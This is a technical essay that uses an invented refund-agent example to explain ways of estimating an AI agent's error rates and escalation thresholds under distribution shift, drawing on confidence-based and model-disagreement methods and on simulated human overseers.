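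These rehearsals cover only changes the designer thinks of. A threshold that works with a shorter return window and missing dates could still fail when a new kind of fraud appears.

### Language models in the overseer's place

A language model can act as the overseer in tasks that have no recorded answer. If a language model will also oversee the agent after launch, the retailer can rehearse with that same model, but if people will oversee the agent, the model only imitates them.

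The closest evidence on how good such imitations are comes from simulated customers. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language-model simulators with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulators were more uniform and cooperative than the people. They gave more information at the start, pushed back less when a conversation went wrong, and often rated the agent more generously. A simulated reviewer with the same habits would overturn too few of the refund agent's decisions.

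The resulting error doesn't always go in one direction, so a retailer couldn't correct it by subtracting a fixed number of points from every result. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on retail tasks. Tests with simulated users underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulated users were also less faithful stand-ins for some groups, and were worst for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

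### Differences between a stand-in and a person

A stand-in's skill directly affects the threshold. In the refund rehearsal, it moved the cheapest escalation rate between 30% and 50%. The stand-in also needs to make mistakes on the kinds of cases a real overseer would get wrong. *FiFAR* (2023), a fraud-detection data set with simulated experts, avoids training a classifier to imitate the experts because such a classifier shares the main model's biases, which can make the two agree more than a model and a person would. The same concern applies to YRC-Bench's validator, because its weakened copy and overseer come from the same training method.

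Simple simulations can be unrealistic in other ways. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) predicts each expert's decisions from a few past ones. This would suit a retailer with few records for each reviewer, but the experiments used ten synthetic experts who were always right on certain classes of image. Real reviewers are rarely right about every request of a given type, and *FiFAR* favours errors that depend on the features of the individual case.

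The overseer in YRC-Bench also acts immediately, while a person needs time to notice a problem and respond. Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, built simulated partners with human limits for a game in which two players land a spacecraft together. On average, a partner takes 140 to 190 milliseconds to react, needs 120 to 150 milliseconds to recover after acting, and misses small changes in speed and tilt. Early evidence suggests that these partners play more like people than unconstrained ones do. Simmons and colleagues have yet to run the human study that will test whether results with simulated partners predict results with people.

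A refund reviewer will spend much longer reading the case than reacting to it. *Problem setting*, in the documentation for duo-ai, a software package for YRC problems, describes a separate penalty for each switch of control. A designer could use this penalty to represent the time the overseer spends catching up. It would count against a threshold that passes a task back and forth, but it would not show what goes wrong while the agent waits.

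The stand-in also does not tire. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) criticises evaluations that assume a perfect, always available reviewer, and instead treats human attention as a limited resource that each escalation uses up. Turan's results on fatigue come from a model, not a study of people, so they can suggest what to vary in a rehearsal but not which values to use.

A person who sees the agent's proposed decision may also accept it without checking. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language-model applications, cites repeated warnings that review becomes a formality when reviewers are overloaded or the output is fluent enough. Its survey found that most independent evaluations of oversight used simulated conditions.

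The retailer can include this deference in a rehearsal. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) simulates experts whose decisions can depend on the model's score to different degrees. Suppose refund reviewers accept the agent's proposal unread on a quarter of requests and are always right on the rest. They would miss about 21 of the agent's 85 errors in bands C and D. Reviewing band C would still pay for itself unless they accepted more than about 48% of proposals unread, so a rough estimate of how often reviewers defer would be enough to decide whether to review it.

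Records of real interventions could replace many of these guesses. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, used data on how useful past interventions had been and how well the robot had progressed alone to train its policy for requesting help. In live missions, the policy reduced unnecessary alerts and gave novice operators better support without making experts perform worse. The retailer will have such records only after its reviewers start work, and can then use them to update the threshold.

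## Estimating errors from the agent's confidence on unlabelled cases

The retailer has a confidence score for each of the 1,000 unlabelled requests from the new shop, and several methods can estimate accuracy from such scores. Each method assumes that a relationship between scores and errors in the source data also holds at the new shop. No method can be right for every kind of shift, so the retailer has to judge whether a method's assumption suits its launch.

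### Average confidence and difference of confidences

The simplest method takes the scores at face value:

estimated accuracy = average confidence score on the target cases

This method works if the scores are calibrated on average at the new shop. Suppose the refund agent is overconfident, with average scores of 0.99, 0.94, 0.84 and 0.70 in bands A to D. Its scores on the new requests then average 88.2%. The agent was right on 88.0% of the old shop's requests, so the method predicts no loss of accuracy, even though the new shop sends twice as many requests in band D.

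The retailer can correct some of this overconfidence with source labels. Temperature scaling divides a model's raw outputs by a constant, which the designer chooses so that confidence matches accuracy on the source data. In tests on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Garg and colleagues found that scaling reduced the estimate's average error from 18.1 to 6.0 percentage points when the target photographs came from other collections. If scaling made the refund scores match the agent's accuracy in every band, which a single constant will rarely do, average confidence would give 81.1%, the same as reweighting by band.

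Difference of confidences uses the source data to correct the estimate instead of the scores:

estimated accuracy = source accuracy − (average source confidence − average target confidence)

The refund agent's average confidence score falls from 92.6% at the old shop to 88.2% at the new one. Subtracting this 4.4-point drop from its 88.0% accuracy at the old shop gives an estimated accuracy of 83.6% at the new one. The method assumes that the agent is equally overconfident at both shops, so that accuracy falls by as much as average confidence. In this example, the agent is more overconfident in the lower confidence bands. If its accuracy in each band stays the same, its overall accuracy falls by 6.9 points instead of 4.4.

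A designer with labelled data from several shifted settings can fit a line that relates the drop in confidence to the drop in accuracy. The line helps only if the new shift resembles those settings. Garg and colleagues fitted one on image collections that contained the same subtypes of object as the training data, then applied it to collections with new subtypes. The line reduced the average error in estimated accuracy from 24.4 to 13.3 points. Their own method, which needs no labels from shifted settings, had an error of 10.2 points.

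### Average Thresholded Confidence

That method, Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), uses only the order of the scores. It has three steps:

1. Measure the error rate on labelled source cases. For the refund agent, this is 12%.
2. Find the cut-off that puts the same share of source cases below it. Band D holds the lowest 10% of the old requests, so the cut-off must also take in the lowest 20 of the 150 requests in band C.
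3. Count the share of target cases below that cut-off. This is the estimated error rate.

If scores are spread evenly within each band, the cut-off lies 13.3% of the way up band C. At the new shop, all 200 requests in band D and about 33 of the 250 in band C fall below it. ATC therefore estimates an error rate of 23.3%, or an accuracy of 76.7%, compared with an accuracy of 81.1% from reweighting.

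Counting every decision below the cut-off as an error includes some right decisions, since about half the agent's decisions in band D are right, and leaves out the errors it makes in the higher bands. On the source data these two miscounts cancel, so the total number of errors is correct.

| Band (invented data) | Old shop: errors | Old shop: below the ATC cut-off | New shop: errors if accuracy in each band holds | New shop: below the ATC cut-off |
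|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| B | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| C | 36 | 20 | 60 | 33 |
| D | 49 | 100 | 98 | 200 |
| Total | 120 | 120 | 189 | 233 |

ATC relies on the miscounts also cancelling in the new setting. They don't cancel here, because band D has doubled in size and ATC counts every request in it as an error. When low scores become more common and accuracy in each band stays the same, ATC overestimates the error rate.

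The designer can use any score that tends to be higher when the agent is right. Garg and colleagues tried the probability of the top answer and negative entropy, which also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other answers. With two possible answers, both scores rank cases in the same order, so they give the same estimate. Temperature scaling also keeps that order when there are two answers, so it can change ATC's estimate only when there are more than two.

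### Errors among handled cases

The retailer needs the error rate among the requests the agent will handle, and ATC can be badly misleading about that rate. The ATC cut-off lies in band C, below the escalation threshold at the lower edge of band B, so every request the agent handles is above the cut-off. Someone who treated each request above the cut-off as correct would conclude that the agent makes no errors on the requests it handles, although it made 35 on the source data.

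The retailer can avoid this by refitting ATC to handled cases only. The agent made 35 errors in 750 handled cases at the old shop, so the new cut-off must have 35 of those cases below it, which puts it 14% of the way up band B. At the new shop, 35 of the 550 handled requests fall below it, giving an estimated selective risk of 6.4%, compared with 5.6% from reweighting. Because the cut-off is based on only 35 observed errors, the estimate has a standard error of about 1 percentage point even if the assumption is right.

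Refitting doesn't make ATC reliable for smaller groups. The new cut-off assigns all 35 errors to band B, an error rate of 14%. Because an error costs as much as 8 reviews, the retailer would escalate any band with an error rate above 12.5%. It would therefore escalate band B because of how ATC assigns errors. Fitting a separate cut-off in each band would give the reweighted estimate again.

The other methods also work on handled cases alone.

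| Method (invented data) | Accuracy on all new requests | Selective risk if the agent handles A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 88.2% | 3.3% |
| Difference of confidences | 83.6% | 5.3% |
| Reweighting by band | 81.1% | 5.6% |
| ATC, fitted separately for each column | 76.7% | 6.4% |
| Truth in world 1 | 81.1% | 5.6% |
| Truth in world 2 | 78.6% | 10.2% |

Of the four methods, only average confidence would lead the retailer to think that it meets a 5% limit. None of them comes close to the selective risk in world 2, where the agent gets 20% of band B wrong because it doesn't know a local rule. ATC's estimate of overall accuracy is closer to the actual accuracy in world 2 than in world 1, but this is a coincidence, because the scores are identical in both.

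### How accurate ATC has been

Garg and colleagues tested the methods on image and text classifiers in 2022. The numbers below are average absolute errors in percentage points, after temperature scaling. "Reweighting" means weighting source errors by confidence, much as the retailer did with its bands.

| Target data | Reweighting | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | ATC with negative entropy |
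|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet categories, other collections | 6.5 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, corrupted images | 10.1 | 8.5 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| Satellite images | 4.3 | 12.8 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Handwritten and printed digits, other collections | 16.0 | 14.8 | 14.6 | 3.5 |
| Familiar categories, new subtypes (best of four sets) | 22.0 | 21.6 | 21.2 | 6.6 |
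| Familiar categories, new subtypes (worst of four sets) | 31.5 | 29.9 | 29.3 | 18.3 |

The paper reports a typical error for ATC of 0.4 to 5.8 points in tests without new subtypes, although its results also include an error of 7.1 points on a set of online comments. The error was about 7 to 18 points in tests with new subtypes, where, for example, a classifier that learned to recognise dogs from some breeds is tested on others. A refund agent that meets a new type of product is in much the same position.

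ATC beat reweighting in every row, even though reweighting is exactly right in world 1. This is probably because the classifiers became less accurate at each level of confidence after the shift, which reweighting by confidence cannot detect. ATC's extra penalty for low scores would have partly made up for this. If so, its success depended on two errors roughly offsetting each other, which a designer can't count on at a new site.

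Even ATC's better results are too imprecise for the retailer's decision. The agent's overall accuracy differs by only 2.5 points between the two worlds, so an estimate that is off by 3 points could easily match the wrong one.

### A model in which ATC works

Garg and colleagues also describe a simple setting in which ATC's estimate approaches the true accuracy as the amount of data grows. Each case has two features. One always indicates the correct answer, and the other, called a spurious feature, usually does. A classifier that uses both can be wrong only when the spurious feature indicates the wrong answer, and the shift changes how often that happens.

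A numerical example shows why the same cut-off keeps working. Suppose that on cases where the shortcut misleads, the classifier's raw score is spread evenly from −2 (confidently wrong) to +6 (confidently right). A quarter of these cases have negative scores and so are wrong. If confidence is the score's distance from zero, a quarter also fall below a confidence cut-off of 1. Suppose also that every case where the shortcut helps has a score above 2, so none of them is wrong or falls below the cut-off. If the shortcut misleads on 10% of source cases, the error rate and the share of cases below the cut-off are both 2.5%, and if it misleads on 40% of target cases, both rise to 10%.

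ATC fails if the reliable feature also becomes weaker. Suppose the raw scores on misleading cases now run only from −2 to +0.5. The classifier gets 80% of these cases wrong, but only 60% lie within 1 of zero, so ATC overestimates the classifier's accuracy. Garg and colleagues identify this kind of narrowing in the reliable feature's range as a source of overestimates.

For the refund agent, the shortcut might be the age of a customer's account, and the reliable feature might be the photographs of a damaged item. ATC could still estimate errors accurately for a shop where more of the honest customers have new accounts. It would underestimate errors if those customers' photographs were also much less clear.

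### Matching confidence to the expected mix of answers

Confidence optimal transport also uses the mix of correct answers in the source data. Optimal transport is the mathematics of turning one distribution into another at the lowest total cost. For the refund agent, the method works like this:

1. Write down 1,000 correct answers in the source proportions: 800 "approve" and 200 "refuse".
2. Pair each new request with one of these answers. The cost of a pair is 1 minus the probability the agent gives to that answer.
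3. Choose the pairing with the lowest total cost. The average cost per request is the estimated error rate.

If the agent proposes exactly 800 approvals and 200 refusals, each request can be paired with the agent's own decision, and the estimated error rate is the same as the one from average confidence. Otherwise, the estimate is at least as high as the one from average confidence.

The method assumes that the mix of correct answers hasn't changed. Suppose the agent proposes 520 refusals at the new shop, as in the earlier label shift example. If only 200 requests should be refused, at least 320 of those refusals are wrong, so the true error rate is at least 32%. The pairing has to match at least 320 of the refusals with "approve". Each of these pairs counts as at least half an error, because the agent gives its chosen answer at least half the probability, so the estimate is at least 16%.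 *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in general, the true error rate is at least the distance between the mix of predicted answers and the mix of correct ones, and the estimate is at least half that distance.

Under label shift, the agent makes the same 520 refusals because 600 requests should be refused, and its error rate is only 16%. If a shop has more fraud, this method could therefore overestimate the agent's errors.

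The assumption suited the radar data better. Zang and colleagues used 71 recordings of the sea off Yantai, China, made over three days with waves of varying strength. They trained eight detectors, each on one recording, and tested each on the other 70. The detectors had to distinguish targets such as buoys and ships from reflections off the waves. The researchers expected the waves to change much more than the proportions of targets.

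They grouped the tests by true error rate and gave each group equal weight so that easy recordings would not dominate the results. The table shows the average absolute error in percentage points.

| Method | Two classes | Five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 32.2 | 38.3 |
| Reweighting by confidence | 32.0 | 36.0 |
| Difference of confidences | 31.5 | 35.1 |
| ATC with negative entropy | 27.1 | 31.4 |
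| Optimal transport | 3.8 | 9.5 |
| Optimal transport with a cut-off | 2.2 | 6.2 |

The confidence-based methods increasingly underestimated the detectors' true error rates as those rates rose, which is when accurate estimates matter most. This happened because the detectors' confidence stayed high when their answers were wrong. ATC's cut-off helped only a little. The last method in the table applies ATC's idea to the pairing costs, choosing a cut-off on the source data so that the share of costs above it matches the error rate. This limits the effect of a few very large costs.

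These results are a strong reason not to treat high confidence as evidence that a launch is safe, but a weaker reason to prefer optimal transport, because the retailer has no labels to show whether the mix of correct decisions is the same at the new shop. The retailer could still use the method to detect possible problems. If the agent proposes to refuse 52% of requests instead of the old shop's 24%, either the new shop is very different or the agent is making many mistakes, and either is a good reason to buy labels before launch.

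### A matrix-based score

Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *MANO*, propose a score that summarises a model's outputs on a whole data set. They convert the raw outputs for each case into positive numbers that add up to 1, then arrange them in a matrix with one row per case and one column per possible answer. With N cases, K answers and entries Q, the score is:

score = [(sum of Q⁴ over all entries) / (N × K)]^(1/4)

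The fourth power gives the most weight to confident predictions. With two possible answers, the score ranges from 0.50 if the model is undecided on every case to 0.84 if it is certain on every case. Assigning each request its band's average score gives the refund agent a result of 0.789 at the old shop and 0.757 at the new one.

The fall suggests lower accuracy, because Xie and colleagues designed the score to rise and fall with accuracy across data sets. But the score is not an estimate of accuracy. To turn 0.757 into an error rate, the retailer would need labelled data from several shops and would have to assume that the new shop follows the same pattern. Without those labels, the retailer could still use the score to rank several new shops by likely accuracy and decide which to audit first.

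The method assumes that few cases lie near the boundaries between answers, and that a case far from a boundary is probably on the right side of it. Xie and colleagues call this low-density separation. The assumption comes from settings where labelled and unlabelled data share a distribution, so a shift between them can break it. Xie and colleagues also prove that their score falls as a standard measure of the model's uncertainty rises. The score therefore cannot detect when an agent becomes more certain and less accurate at the same time.

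Part of the method reduces the effect of overconfidence. Softmax, the usual way to convert a model's raw outputs to probabilities, applies an exponential function that magnifies any errors in those outputs. When the method infers from the unlabelled outputs that they are poorly calibrated, it replaces the exponential with the quadratic 1 + q + q²/2, where q is the raw output. Xie and colleagues report that the complete method did better than 11 others across 12 benchmarks.

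### A separate correction for each decision

The methods above apply the same correction to every case, but a model can be overconfident about some answers and underconfident about others. At the old shop, the refund agent was right on 95% of its 760 proposed approvals but only 67% of its 240 refusals. A single correction could match its overall accuracy of 88% while overstating the accuracy of refusals and understating that of approvals.

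*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) presents MOVAL, a free software tool that fits a separate correction for each predicted class. With ATC, for example, the retailer would fit one cut-off that 5% of proposed approvals fall below and another that 33% of proposed refusals fall below. MOVAL can also combine several confidence scores and correction methods by averaging their calibrated probabilities.

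Li and colleagues tested the tool mainly on medical images, but 190 of the 197 shifts in their classification tasks were artificial distortions of ordinary photographs. Across all 197, fitting ATC separately for each class reduced its average error from 4.4 to 3.5 points. The combined version had an error of 3.1 points, compared with 4.9 for the best existing method. The other seven shifts were sets of skin-lesion images from different institutions, on which the combined version's error averaged 3.9 points.

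The results were much less consistent when models outlined organs or lesions on scans. Li and colleagues estimated the F1 score, which is high only if the model marks most of the organ or lesion and little else. The table gives the combined version's average error in points.

| Scans | Artificial distortions | Real changes of scanner or site |
|---|---|---|
| Heart | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| Prostate | 1.7 | 1.6 |
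| Brain lesions | 2.1 | 25.5 |

On brain lesions, the tool was off by 2 points when the researchers distorted the original scans, but by more than 25 when the scans came from 12 other scanners. ATC with a single cut-off was off by about 40 points on the same scans. Tests with artificial distortions would not have warned a hospital about errors this large. The prostate results show that real changes don't always cause them, but the artificial tests didn't reveal which task would be affected.

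Estimates for rare classes were also poor. On the skin-lesion images, the combined version's average error was 3.9 points for accuracy but 23 points for sensitivity, the share of cases in a class that the model finds. For a refund agent, the equivalent would be estimating overall accuracy well but estimating badly how much fraud the agent catches.

Fitting a separate correction for each class does not remove the effect of label shift. In the refund example, if 60% of requests deserved refusal, the agent's refusals would be right 92% of the time instead of 67%, and its approvals 75% instead of 95%, so neither correction from the old shop would fit. In a similar test, Li and colleagues kept only the two rarest of ten classes in the target data. Separate corrections reduced the average error from 27.0 points to 21.7, which would still be too large to support a decision.

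They describe MOVAL as an aid to monitoring that cannot guarantee safety. About 60 labelled source cases per class were enough for stable results. They recommend manual review or more labels if the estimated performance is too low, if different confidence scores give very different estimates, or if the mix of classes seems to have changed a lot. The refund agent's 520 proposed refusals would meet the last condition.

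### Why calibration is no easier

Estimating accuracy in the new shop is closely related to two other problems: recalibrating the scores for that shop and estimating how many requests there should be refused. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) proves that, for yes-or-no decisions, a perfect solution to any one of the three would solve the other two. A designer may therefore not avoid the difficulty of estimating accuracy by working on one of the other problems instead.

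- **From calibration to accuracy.** Split the requests by the agent's decision and calibrate the scores in each group. The average probability that the decision is right is the agent's accuracy.
- **From accuracy to the mix of answers.** Multiply the share of proposed refusals by their accuracy, then add the share of proposed approvals multiplied by their error rate. At the old shop, this is 24% × 67% + 76% × 5%, or 20%, which is the share of requests that should be refused.
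- **From the mix of answers to calibration.** Group the requests that have the same score and estimate the share of each group that should be refused. That share is the calibrated probability for the score.

The proofs require a method that works on any group of cases, including all requests with the same score, so an estimate of total accuracy is not enough. A method that could reliably find the error rate in band B, and in any other group the retailer chose, would also calibrate the agent at the new shop. The retailer therefore can't avoid the problem of missing labels by switching between error estimation and calibration.

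The connection does let designers borrow methods. Moreo adapted techniques from each field to the other two, and the adapted versions were often competitive with specialised ones. In one set of calibration tests, three language models (BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa) learned to classify reviews from one website and were then tested on a growing share of reviews from another. Calibration methods adapted from difference of confidences and from two techniques for estimating the mix of answers had the lowest errors overall.

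None of the four specialised calibration methods did better overall than Platt scaling, a standard correction that uses only source labels and ignores the shift. Three of them beat it when the models were trained on business reviews and tested on film reviews, which was probably the largest shift. In separate tests with label shift, on tabular data rather than text, all four did much better than Platt scaling, and the one designed for label shift did best by a wide margin. A designer who knows what kind of shift to expect can therefore gain a lot from a matching method, but the retailer doesn't know, and its unlabelled requests fit more than one explanation.

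### Language models

A language model that chooses between "approve" and "refuse" can give each option a probability, so all of these methods apply to it. Garg and colleagues' text experiments used DistilBERT, a small language model they trained further for each task. Those experiments produced ATC's errors of 1.6 points on Amazon reviews and about 7 on online comments.

Current agent models can be well calibrated on average but badly calibrated on particular groups of cases, as GPT-5-mini was in experiments by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju. If most cases in a new workplace came from a group on which the model is overconfident, its average confidence would far exceed its accuracy, even if the two had matched on the source data. A retailer should therefore check the method on separate groups of source data, such as product types, before relying on it for a new mix of cases.

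Improving the confidence score can help more than improving the formula that estimates errors from it. In the SHIFT-JEV study, a learned risk score remained much more reliable under shift than the highest option probability, especially on the smaller model. ATC can also use a learned score, because it depends only on how the score orders the cases. The designer would have to fit the ATC cut-off on labelled cases that the risk model hadn't trained on, because the model's scores would separate right from wrong decisions unrealistically well on its own training cases.

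Probabilities are harder to interpret for free-text answers because a model can word the same correct answer in many ways. A low probability for one wording may reflect the choice of words rather than uncertainty about the facts. The designer therefore needs a separate score for whether the answer is right, such as the model's stated confidence or the output of a second model. The designer also needs to set a new cut-off whenever the model or its prompt changes.

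### Long sequences of actions

When a case is a long sequence of actions, the retailer needs to know whether the whole run succeeds, and the average confidence of individual steps can be very misleading. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps to resolve a complaint, errors are independent, and any error ruins the run. If each step is right 98% of the time, 67% of runs will succeed. If each step is right 97% of the time, only 54% will. A 1-point error in the estimate for each step therefore leads to an error of more than 12 points for the run.

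Steps are rarely independent. An early misunderstanding can spoil all the later steps, while a capable agent may notice a mistake and correct it. Multiplying the step probabilities could therefore give an estimate that is too low or too high. It is safer to compute one score for each run and fit it to labels for whole runs, as KnowNo and ToolChain-CRC did. ATC works as before with a score that needs no labels to compute, such as the lowest confidence in any action taken. The designer chooses the cut-off so that the share of labelled source runs scoring below it equals their failure rate, then counts the target runs below it.

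The methods that need a fixed list of answers don't transfer as easily. A complaint can have many acceptable resolutions, so the matrix-based score has no obvious set of columns. A designer could reduce the answers to "success" and "failure" and have a second model give each a probability. But confidence optimal transport would then have to assume that successes and failures are as common in the new setting as in the source data, which amounts to assuming the error rate the designer wants to estimate.

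Unlabelled runs are also harder to collect than unlabelled requests. The retailer can score a refund request without letting the agent act on it. In a longer task, what the agent sees at step 10 depends on what it did in the first nine, so the retailer needs a safe copy of the environment where the agent can act. Recordings of staff doing the same task would include situations the agent might never reach and leave out some of the problems its own actions could cause.

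Escalation also changes the runs. If the agent hands over at the first low score, it completes only the runs in which every step stayed above the threshold, and the retailer has to refit ATC to source runs that meet the same condition. Longer runs are more likely to be escalated. A threshold that escalates 2% of steps would escalate about a third of 20-step runs if low scores occurred independently. If the overseer returns control after fixing a problem, the agent continues from a state that may not appear in any run it completed alone. The retailer would then need runs that include the overseer, or a stand-in, before it could fit a cut-off.

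## Estimating errors from disagreement between models

The agent's own scores won't reveal its confident mistakes, but a second model might decide the same request differently. Whenever two models disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong. The retailer can count disagreements at the new shop without any labels. To turn the count into an error rate, the retailer has to assume something about how often the models make the same mistake.

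### Three judges without an answer key

Suppose three judges answer the same yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, so a mistake by one makes a mistake by another no more or less likely. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be their accuracies. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement of judges 1 and 2 = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Doubling this and subtracting 1 turns it into a product:

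2 × agreement − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

In an invented example, judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of questions, judges 1 and 3 on 66%, and judges 2 and 3 on 62%. The three products are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves only judge 1:

(2p₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

So 2p₁ − 1 is 0.8, and judge 1 is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% for judge 2 and 70% for judge 3. The square root could also be −0.8, which would give accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%, so the designer has to know that the judges are right more than half the time.

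Now suppose that all three judges make the same mistake on 10% of questions and behave as before on the rest.

| Invented data | True accuracy | Accuracy from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 81% | 90.4% |
| Judge 2 | 72% | 82.9% |
| Judge 3 | 63% | 74.0% |

The shared mistakes count as agreement, so the three agreement rates rise to 76.6%, 69.4% and 65.8% even though every judge becomes less accurate. If all three judges had been right on that 10% of questions, the agreement rates would be the same, but the true accuracies would be 91%, 82% and 73%. The formula gives the same estimates in both cases, and they are nearly correct only when the judges are right on those questions.

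The refund agent's extra errors in world 2 are of this kind. It approves refunds for opened electronics because nobody gave it the new shop's rule, and other models without the rule would probably approve them too. A second model with the shop's written policy in its prompt would be a better check, because it could disagree on those requests.

### From medical charts to agreement equations

Dawid and Skene (1979) were the first to address this problem, according to the history in Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*. They estimated the error rates of doctors who reviewed medical charts, using only the doctors' answers and not the correct diagnoses. Their method starts from provisional answers, such as the majority opinion, and scores each doctor against them. It then works out the answers again, giving more weight to the doctors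 who scored well, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. It assumes that the doctors' errors are independent of one another among cases with the same true answer.

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014) wrote equations that link agreement rates to error rates, and the three-judge formula is their solution for independent errors. In *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024) point out that this formula is flawed because judges who find one kind of question harder than the other will tend to fail together on the harder kind, even if their errors are independent within each kind.

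Suppose 80% of refund requests deserve approval, and three models each get 5% of those wrong and 50% of the rest wrong. Each model is right 86% of the time, but the formula gives 90%. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues avoid this error by using how often each of the eight possible combinations of three models' answers occurs. Their solution still assumes that the models' errors are independent among requests that deserve approval and among those that don't. When that assumption fails, the solution sometimes returns an impossible value, such as a complex number, from which the designer can tell that something is wrong.

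### Repeated training runs

The Generalization Disagreement Equality (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2022) assumes calibration instead of independence. If a designer trains the same network twice with different random seeds, the share of new cases on which the two runs disagree is often close to their error rate. For cases from the training distribution, this holds only if the runs are calibrated as a group, meaning that when 70% of runs choose an answer, that answer is right 70% of the time.

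Suppose 70% of runs on a yes-or-no question say "approve", and "approve" is right in 70% of such cases. A randomly chosen run is then right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%, and two randomly chosen runs agree with the same probability. For yes-or-no questions, assuming that accuracy equals the agreement rate amounts to assuming that each run shares half its errors with another run. Under that assumption, an agreement rate of 74% means an accuracy of 74%, compared with about 85% if errors are independent.

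Group calibration can fail after a shift. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) used raw agreement between models to estimate accuracy on ten shifted image data sets. The estimates were off by an average of 2.6 to 9.0 percentage points, depending on the data set.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) estimate the agent's accuracy from how often it agrees with an ensemble of reference models. Since the reference models may also do badly on target data, the method improves them by self-training, in which models learn from their own predictions on unlabelled cases. The estimate will still be too high wherever the reference models share the agent's mistakes, which is one reason other methods train critics to disagree with the agent.

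### Agreement-on-the-line

Miller and colleagues (2021) had noticed that when many models face the same shift, their source and target accuracies often fall close to a straight line. Drawing that line requires target labels. Baek and colleagues found that agreement rates between pairs of neural networks fall on almost the same line, and those need no labels. Their method has five steps:

1. Train several networks for the same task and measure each one's accuracy on labelled source data.
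2. For every pair of networks, measure how often they agree on source data and on target data.
3. Apply the probit transform to every rate. This is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. It makes the points fit a line better.
4. Fit a line to the agreement rates and check that the fit is very close, with an R² of at least 0.95.
5. Put the agent's transformed source accuracy into the equation for the line, and convert the result back to a percentage.

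Suppose, as an invented example, that three pairs of refund models agree on 90%, 85% and 80% of the old shop's requests and on 84%, 78% and 72% of the new shop's. On the probit scale, the line fitted to these rates has a slope of 0.934 and an intercept of −0.201. The agent's 88% accuracy at the old shop is 1.175 on that scale. The line maps this to 0.897, which converts back to an estimated accuracy of 81.5% at the new shop. This is close to the true accuracy in world 1, 81.1%. In world 2 the estimate would be the same, but the true accuracy would be 78.6%.

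This simple version is called ALine-S. A second version, ALine-D, also uses the target agreement of each particular model. For every pair of models, with all rates transformed and a as the slope:

average target accuracy = target agreement + a × (average source accuracy − source agreement)

Each pair gives one equation, so three models are enough to solve for three unknown accuracies.

Baek and colleagues tested the method on more than 20 shifts with hundreds of networks. The table gives the method's average absolute errors, in percentage points, for some of the main results, alongside those of ATC, the confidence-based method.

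| Target data | R² of at least 0.95 for agreement | ALine-D | ATC | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.2 (new photographs, same categories) | Yes | 3.9 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| ImageNetV2 (new photographs, same categories) | Yes | 2.1 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| Satellite images | Yes | 1.3 | 1.5 | 9.0 |
| Cancer tissue | No | 5.5 | 11.9 | 6.8 |
| Wildlife camera traps | No | 5.0 | 12.1 | 7.4 |

The paper reports errors of 2 points or less on data sets where agreement lies on a line, which slightly understates the error on CIFAR-10.2. ALine-D is only slightly more accurate than ATC on these data sets, but it did equally well on weak and strong models, whereas ATC was often wrong about weak ones.

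A designer can use saved copies of a single network from different stages of training instead of a large collection of networks. When Baek and colleagues did this on two data sets, their estimates had errors of 2.2 and 3.6 points. The method does need neural networks, because agreement and accuracy followed different lines for random forests and other older kinds of model.

### Where the line breaks

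Confidence-based methods lack a check like the one in step 4. On the cancer-tissue images, the R² was 0.23 for agreement and 0.26 for accuracy, so a designer without labels would have known from the agreement figure not to trust the line. But the check relies on a pattern that Baek and colleagues observed in their data sets, and that pattern may not hold in a new one. Garg and colleagues' impossibility result implies that some shifts will pass the check and still give a wrong estimate.

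Source and target accuracy can also be negatively correlated, so that models that do better on source data do worse on target data. Baek and colleagues mention earlier reports of this, and *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) examines how noisy data can contribute to it. A shortcut could have the same effect on refund decisions. Suppose fraud came mostly from new accounts at the old shop but comes mostly from old accounts at the new shop. The models that relied most on account age would be the most accurate at the old shop and the least accurate at the new one. Two models that relied only on account age would agree on every request at both shops, so their agreement would not reveal the drop in accuracy.

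The method is also less dependable for the kind of model that most agents now use. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested large pretrained models after a little further training. Copies of one model agreed too often on target data when they were trained on the same data in a different order, or on different parts of it. Only copies whose final layer started from different random values gave reliable results. On one set of reading-comprehension questions, estimates from those copies were off by an average of 6.3% of the true score, compared with 10.3% for copies with reordered data and 16.2% for copies with different data.

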